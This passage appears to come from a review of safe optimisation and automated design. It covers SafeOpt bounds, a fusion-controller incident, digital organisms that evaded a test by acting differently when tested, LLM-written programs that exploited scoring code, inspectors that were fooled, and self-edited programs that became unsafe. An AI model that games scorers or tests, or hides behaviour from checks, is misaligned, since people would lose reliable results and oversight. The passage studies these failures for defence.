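Suppose a walking robot's torso must stay at least 20 centimetres above the ground, and the search is adjusting the length of its stride. For a 40-centimetre stride, the model predicts a lowest height of 30 centimetres with a standard deviation of 4. With *β* = 2, the bound is 22, so the robot is allowed to try this stride. For a 50-centimetre stride, the model predicts 36 centimetres with a standard deviation of 10. The bound is 16, so the robot is not yet allowed to try it. After tests of strides in between, the standard deviation might fall to 6. If the prediction is still 36, the bound is now 24 and the robot can try the longer stride.

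Among the designs that pass, SafeOpt tests those that might be the best and those whose results might let more designs pass. It therefore spreads outward from designs that the researchers already know to be safe, and it can't start without at least one. If a better group of designs lies beyond a band of unsafe ones, SafeOpt may never reach it.

If *β* is large enough, the lower bound is guaranteed to hold for every design at every step, with a probability the user chooses. Under a normal distribution, the true value falls below a bound set two standard deviations under the mean about 2.3 percent of the time. If a search tried 100 designs whose bounds all lay exactly at the limit, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe test would be about 90 percent.

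The mathematics gives a safe value for *β* only if random measurement errors follow a distribution without heavy tails. SafeOpt also assumes a known limit on how steeply the safety measure can change from one design to the next. The hardest requirement to meet is an upper limit on the measure's "RKHS norm", which quantifies how complicated a function is by the standards of the chosen statistical model. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that they know of no way to derive this limit from what engineers usually know about a machine.

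They also report that, as far as they know, all earlier implementations had replaced the theoretical *β* with a rule of thumb, usually the constant 2, and so lost the guarantee. In their simulations, this caused serious errors in the bounds even on fairly easy problems. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, finds that most practical applications still set *β* to a constant such as 2 or 3.

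Fiedler and colleagues propose a replacement called LoSBO, which uses only the limit on steepness, *L*, and a limit *E* on the size of any measurement error. If a test of design *xᵢ* gave the result *yᵢ*, another design *x* counts as safe when

$$y_i-E-L\,|x-x_i|\;\ge\;h$$

Suppose the robot kept its torso 30 centimetres off the ground with a 40-centimetre stride, the sensor is never off by more than 2 centimetres (*E*), and changing the stride by 1 centimetre changes the height by at most 1.5 centimetres (*L*). The robot may then try any stride between about 35 and 45 centimetres. If *L* and *E* are right, this rule can't allow an unsafe test. But if the height can actually change by 3 centimetres per centimetre of stride, it could fall to 13 centimetres at the edge of that range.

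An engineer can sometimes get *L* from physics or a detailed simulation, although this isn't trivial either, according to the 2026 review. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) describes the first use of the method on a real safety-critical problem, tuning a controller for a car.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) keeps the RKHS norm but replaces the user's guess with a deliberately high estimate from the data. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) gives up some safety to handle designs with many adjustable parts. It tries a design if the *upper* confidence bound is acceptable, which lets it reach separate groups of safe designs. This rule works only when the user requires less than a 50 percent probability that each test is safe, which may be acceptable for a cheap robot on a soft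 mat but is hardly acceptable for a car.

### A fusion reactor, an antenna and new viruses

These methods can protect only what someone measures. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, in place. Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the coils. Dharna and colleagues quote Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the project, on its first success, when the controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds.

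The controller had done this partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists would never have used the coils this way. They were impressed, but they asked the team not to run the controller again in case something broke. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and the new version also kept the plasma stable.

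The score measured the plasma but not the strain on the machine, so the controller would have passed a safety rule based on the same measurements. The physicists were able to stop it because they knew the machine and had the authority to refuse another run. Riedmiller told the story in an interview and gave no figures for the strain, so it is unclear how close the machine came to damage. With a strain gauge and an automatic cut-off, the first hardware run wouldn't have depended on the physicists noticing the strain in time.

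An antenna is easier to test because engineers can specify nearly everything it has to do. The three small satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, launched in March 2006, carried antennas that were designed by evolutionary search and looked like bent paper clips. *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hornby et al., 2006) describes the work. The search scored its designs in a radio-wave simulator. Engineers then built prototypes, measured their signals and put the flight versions through the tests required for space hardware.

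The first evolved antenna met its requirements, but NASA then changed the satellites' planned orbit, and the design no longer suited the mission. The antenna worked as well as before, but its test results were no longer evidence about the job it would have to do. The team changed the score to match the new requirements and had a replacement about a month later.

The first physical test of a design that can copy itself already carries some of the risks of using it. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used models trained on DNA to propose complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They selected 302 designs to test in the laboratory and assembled 285, of which 16 were viable.

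All 285 designs had passed the researchers' checks on a computer, but only about one in 18 worked in the laboratory. The laboratory test was therefore still necessary, and the safeguards had to be in place before it began. The researchers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the models' training data. They based their designs on a well-studied virus that infects only bacteria, and tested them on harmless laboratory strains. The choice of host limited what the designs could do in their first trial, much as a cap on motor current limits a robot.

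### Organisms that stopped copying during the test

A test can also mislead when it differs from real use in a way that a design can detect. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated creatures that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers always alternated the two, and the search produced neural networks that ignored the objects and switched between eating and not eating. Randomizing the order fixed this.

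Wilke and colleagues ran into a more persistent problem in research published in 2001 on digital organisms, which are self-copying programs like those in Tierra. To study how the organisms adapt to harmful mutations, Charles Ofria tried to block any mutation that made them copy faster. After each mutation, the system paused and measured the mutant in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise again.

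The organisms could copy themselves faster by performing tasks on input numbers, and the test environment always supplied the same numbers. Some mutants stopped copying themselves when they received those numbers. They looked harmless in the test, so the system kept them, and they then copied themselves quickly in the main environment.

Dharna and colleagues compare this with a 2024 test in which the language model Claude 3 Opus had to find one sentence in a large collection of documents. The model found the sentence and added that someone might have put it there to test whether the model was paying attention. It still did what the test asked, so the example shows that a model can notice a test, but not that it behaves differently in one.

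Ofria first made the test resemble real use by drawing its inputs at random, as in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards.

Repeating the test would have caught many of these organisms. An organism that performs a task half the time has about one chance in 1,000 of not performing it in any of ten tests. But one that performs the task one time in 20 would go undetected in all ten 60 percent of the time.

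Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment instead of relying on a separate test. The system removed any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors. Organisms could no longer gain by copying slowly in the test and quickly afterwards, because the system now measured their speed in the main environment.

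## Limiting the search without losing discoveries

Ofria finally solved his problem by limiting which organisms the search could keep. Designers can also limit what a search proposes. Either kind of limit may exclude good designs along with exploits, and unexpected designs are most at risk because nobody thought to allow for them.

### A smaller set of parts

*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes Melvin, a program that designs experiments with light. Melvin builds virtual experiments from common optics laboratory components, such as lasers and beam splitters, and a simulator calculates what each arrangement would produce. When an arrangement proves useful, Melvin adds it to its toolbox as a single part, so its designs can become complicated while still using only components that a laboratory can obtain.

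Programs can also be restricted, for example to arithmetic formulas with no commands for opening files. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that running code written by a language model seems particularly prone to reward hacking, probably more so than evolving "more restricted classes of objects". Some FunSearch programs returned complex numbers to scoring code written for real numbers, which a fixed output format would prevent.

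A restriction can also help a search find better designs. The FunSearch researchers noticed that some high-scoring programs treated points identically if they differed only by certain rotations of their coordinates. They then limited the search to sets of points with this symmetry. In this much smaller design space, the search quickly found much larger sets, which led to the biggest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound on how many points a grid can hold with no three in a line. But the researchers knew which restriction to choose only because an earlier, wider search had produced code they could read.

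Choosing restrictions without such knowledge is risky. Suppose a design has ten positions, each of which can hold any of 20 kinds of part. Removing half the kinds leaves one in every 1,024 possible designs. If a good design needs four particular kinds and the designers remove ten at random, the chance that all four remain is about 4 percent. The tokamak team removed only the coils that had strained the machine, and the search still found a working controller.

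Restricting the parts doesn't repair the evaluator. Sims's swimming creatures used only the blocks and joints he allowed, and still exploited his simulator.

### Penalties and absolute constraints

Designers often handle a constraint by subtracting points for each violation. Suppose a valid design scores 10, and an invalid one scores 18 with three violations. If each violation costs 2 points, the invalid design still wins by 12 to 10. It loses only if the penalty weight *w* satisfies

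$$18-3w<10,\qquad\text{or}\qquad w>\tfrac{8}{3}$$

A weight of 3 would be enough here, but another invalid design might score 100 with a single violation, which would require a weight above 90. Designers seldom know the highest score an invalid design can reach, so they can't be sure any particular weight is large enough.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, warns that the system may find it can get a higher total score by ignoring a constraint. The guide recommends making the penalty much larger and, if that fails, adding a sentence to the problem description saying that designs that violate the constraint are invalid regardless of score. That sentence is only an instruction to the language model. The constraint is absolute only if the harness rejects every invalid design or ranks it below every valid one.

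Absolute constraints can make good designs harder to reach. Suppose two changes would turn a valid design that scores 10 into a valid one that scores 15, but either change alone breaks the constraint. If the harness discards every invalid design, the search has to make both changes at once. One solution is to keep some invalid designs in a separate archive, where they can serve as parents but can never be returned as the final result. This is suitable only when testing an invalid design does no harm. For example, the harness should reject a robot controller that exceeds the motor current limit before running it on the robot.

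An absolute rule also needs a reliable test. Google Cloud advises checking how long a program takes, because one that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded the answer. But a program that replaces a long calculation with a newly discovered formula could be just as fast. A suspiciously short running time is a good reason to inspect a program, but not to reject it automatically.

### Inspecting programs before they become parents

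People can't inspect thousands of programs, so some laboratories use a language model to check them. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a second AI agent reads each program after it receives its score and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents, which prevents them from taking over the population.

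Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on the 26-circle packing problem, in which the score is the sum of the radii. Each setting ran twice with the same budget for language-model use:

| Model writing the programs | Can look up past attempts | Inspection | Programs per run | Flagged as exploits | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
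| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | No | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Without inspection, the stronger model produced programs that scored above ten billion. This is impossible. Circles that don't overlap have a total area of at most 1 in this square, so the sum of 26 radii can't exceed

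$$\sqrt{26/\pi}\approx 2.88$$

After these runs, Ishibashi and colleagues removed all scores above 3, and the best remaining score was as high as any that Vesper reached with inspection. The published scores show a tie at best, although the paper says that inspection improved the stronger model's results. Inspection also used part of the budget, so the stronger model wrote about a quarter fewer programs. A cutoff of 3 uses much less of the budget, but it would miss an exploit that produced a score of 2.7.

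The results suggest that the stronger model produced more exploits. The weaker model did all the inspecting, so it might have missed exploits in its own programs, but its uninspected runs contained no impossible scores either. Two models and one task are too few to establish a general trend.

Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often the inspector was wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are exploits, and an inspector catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the legitimate programs. It would flag 135 programs, 45 of them legitimate, and miss ten exploits. Those 45 may include some of the most valuable programs if the inspector tends to mistake unfamiliar methods for exploits.

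A search can also learn to produce candidates that the inspector misclassifies. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that this happened in Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. Some prompts caused the classifier to label safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work. To limit the damage from such errors, a laboratory can store flagged programs separately instead of deleting them, and have people check samples of both flagged and accepted programs.

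### Patching and running again

When researchers find an exploit, they usually repair the flaw and run the search again. Suppose the search can reach *K* flaws, each round exposes one, and each repair introduces *r* new flaws on average. If *r* is below 1, the expected number of repairs is

$$K+Kr+Kr^2+\dots=\frac{K}{1-r}$$

If each repair introduces *r* new flaws on average, the expected number of repairs needed to clear ten initial flaws is 20 when *r* is 0.5 and 100 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected number has no limit.

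Repairs that remove the cause of an exploit shorten this process. Replacing Euler's method in a simulator can eliminate many energy exploits at once, whereas the hide-and-seek penalties for going near the walls only delayed the trick they were meant to stop. The process may start again if the laboratory enlarges the design space or uses a stronger search, because either change can let the search find more flaws.

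The whole archive should be retested after each repair. Otherwise an exploit keeps its high score from before the repair, and the search continues to build on it.

### Two solutions that looked impossible

In March 2014, Mario Krenn used Melvin to look for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link that makes measurements of separate particles agree. Krenn used colours to explain the task to Dharna and colleagues. A pair of photons (particles of light) has three-dimensional entanglement if both can be red, both green or both blue. Krenn gave Melvin two crystals and expected each to produce one pair. With three possibilities for each pair, he thought the maximum was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but a week later Melvin had found a state with ten.

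Krenn would have lost the discovery if he had programmed the harness to reject values above nine as errors. Georgiev and colleagues could safely treat scores above 0.411 as errors because mathematicians had proved that limit, but Krenn's limit depended on his assumption that each crystal would produce one pair. In Melvin's design, one crystal produces all four photons, and their quantum state combines the possibility that it was the first crystal with the possibility that it was the second. The photons' paths don't reveal which crystal they came from, so their source becomes another property that can be entangled.

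Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, worked this out after several days of discussion. Melvin had rediscovered a technique from an experiment in the early 1990s that Krenn didn't know about, and nobody had connected it with entanglement. Once the researchers understood the idea, they could apply it by hand to many other cases. It also led them to a link with graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Several groups have since run laboratory tests of predictions based on that link. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) reports that laboratories have built many of the experiments that Melvin and its successors designed.

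Batra and colleagues found the simulated humanoid's hip gait only after they removed the rule that ends a trial at a fall, which shows that an existing limit can exclude a discovery. Without that rule, a robot that walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes about on the ground gets a poor total reward, so the learning algorithm undervalues the good steps. But the rule also ended the trial of any gait that began with a fall. The researchers had assumed that a gait in which the feet never touch the ground was impossible.

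Removing the fall rule in simulation risked only some computing time. A laboratory can run a small part of each search without a particular limit and store the results in a separate archive to see which designs the limit excludes. On a real robot, the fall rule might also prevent damage, so removing it would need much more care.

### Telling a discovery from an exploit

Krenn's ten-dimensional state and the impossible circle scores both exceeded what the researchers thought possible, so surprise alone doesn't distinguish a discovery from an exploit. A discovery should still work when the test changes, because it doesn't depend on a flaw in the test as an exploit does.

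The first step in checking a result is to reproduce it with new random numbers or new measurements. This removes lucky scores, but an exploit will often succeed again. The second step is to test the design with code or equipment that other people built separately, which exposes flaws that the two tests don't share. The third is to explain the result by identifying the feature responsible, predicting what will happen without it, and testing the prediction. The last is to decide whether the design does what the laboratory wanted.

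Suppose 100 surprising results include 30 lucky scores, 60 exploits and 10 discoveries. Reproducing the results removes the lucky scores. If the independent test exposes 80 percent of the exploits, 12 remain, and 10 of the 22 surviving results are discoveries. If the search for an explanation then exposes three quarters of the remaining exploits, 3 are left, and 10 of the last 13 results are discoveries. The real proportions will differ, and some discoveries may fail the independent test because it has flaws of its own.

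Designs are easier to explain in some design spaces than in others. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* notes that people can often interpret designs made from distinct parts, an advantage over adjusting continuous settings. A good explanation should apply beyond the original case, as one did when Krenn's team used it to build further examples by hand.

The final decision depends on the laboratory's goal. Sims's toppling towers would pass the first three checks, because falling is real physics and easy to explain, but he wanted creatures that walk. The hip gait is a discovery if the laboratory is looking for varied ways of moving, but a failure if it wants upright walking. If a design works but nobody can explain it, the laboratory can keep it in the sandbox to study it further without putting it to use.

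### The dispute over open-ended search

These checks are harder to apply in open-ended search, which keeps producing new kinds of candidates without a fixed final goal. Ecoffet and colleagues see a basic tension there between creativity and control. The designer sets incentives for a whole system, much as a regulator does for an economy, and can't easily predict what it will produce. They imagine one society that may discover dangerous weapons because scientists can study and share anything, and another that may discover very little because a central agency controls research.

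Ecoffet and colleagues cite mixed evidence from biology. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and caused severe ecological damage. The researchers propose directly measuring the tension between limiting a search and preserving its discoveries. In one test, a search would have to fill chosen cells of a MAP-Elites grid with good designs without ever finding a high-scoring design for a forbidden cell. They offer few confident recommendations because the evidence is limited.

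In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that limits have to change along with the system. A rule that suits today's designs may not suit later ones, so passing a safety test once is not enough. They suggest keeping the search close to designs known to be safe and limiting how much each design may differ from the last. They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two makes the third worse.

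Limits do need updating because such systems change, but the trilemma is less convincing. As evidence, Sheth and colleagues cite a fast-growing collection of software for AI agents in which an audit found 512 security flaws. This shows that growth can outpace security, but not that it must. A search that wastes half its budget on exploits could become both faster and safer once its designers fix the flaw being exploited.

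Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, defend open-ended search. They argue that AI systems can't surpass people across a wide range of tasks just by learning from fixed collections of data, and must also create and test new knowledge. Their definition of open-endedness requires an observer who tries to predict what the system will produce. Let *ℓ(t, T)* be the observer's error in predicting product *T* after seeing the first *t* products. The system is novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T′* with

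$$E[\ell(t,T')]>E[\ell(t,T)]$$

and it is learnable if, whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*,

$$E[\ell(t',T)]<E[\ell(t,T)]$$

The products of an open-ended system keep getting harder to predict for an observer who stops learning, but an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting them. If the products become too complicated for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for human observers. Hughes and colleagues therefore argue that people must be able to understand what the system produces for it to be useful and safe.

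They expect that people can guide such systems, for example by giving feedback during the search or building systems that explain what they produce. But they concede that nobody yet knows how to direct a system effectively toward a goal while keeping it open-ended. The disagreement is partly about timing. Hughes and colleagues want safety and open-endedness to develop together, while Sheth and colleagues want the safety problems addressed before large-scale deployment.

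### When old tests no longer apply

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when conditions change after a program has passed its tests. The experiment began with correct programs that checked for permission before every protected action. Language models repeatedly edited the programs to make them run more efficiently, and a new version could replace the old one only if it passed a full set of tests. After four rounds, the researchers changed the rules so that permission could also be withdrawn at a higher level.

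Some of the more efficient programs stored an earlier permission and checked it again only when a local version number changed. Under the new rules, a permission could end without that number changing. Of 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe, although all had passed the original tests. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often failed to do permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The original programs also stayed correct because they checked the permission every time.

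The researchers then compared several ways of recovering, including in archives built with parts of OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine:

| Change to the procedure | Cases | Unsafe at the end without the change | Unsafe at the end with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest programs under the new rules before they run | 72 | 22 | 0 |
| Replace old scores in the archive | 48 | 22 | 0 |
| Edit the original program instead of the failed one | 42 | 14 | 1 |

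In the first comparison, retesting only the program to be edited left all 22 unsafe programs running. In the second, every archive that kept an unsafe program also contained a correct one, but the old scores ranked the unsafe program higher. On independent tests with new combinations of events, three of the 48 programs chosen with updated scores were still unsafe, compared with 25 chosen with old scores.

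The third comparison kept the same rules but started from programs that had already failed. Editing the original program helped some language models more than others, and one model repaired its programs from either starting point.

Under one common rule, the current program keeps running if every proposed replacement fails, even when tests have detected that the current program fails too. In a direct comparison of two rules, returning to the original program instead restored safety in all 14 such cases. The program a system returns to also has to pass the current tests, and if no program passes, the system should pause.

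The search can be made safe and still improve programs. In a separate set of 288 comparisons, searches that used full testing, or returned to an earlier program that passed the current tests, ended with correct programs that needed on average over 43 percent fewer resources to run than the originals. This saving doesn't count the resources used for testing. If the original uses 1 unit per run and testing uses 100 units, a program that saves 43 percent has to run about 233 times to save as much as the testing used.

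These results support the argument that limits need updating, and show that a search can keep useful improvements when its limits are updated. But the search had a fixed goal, and the researchers introduced the new conditions themselves, began with correct programs, and assumed their tests were right. In an open-ended search, new kinds of candidates could make the tests outdated even if the outside rules stayed the same, and people might not know which new tests to write.
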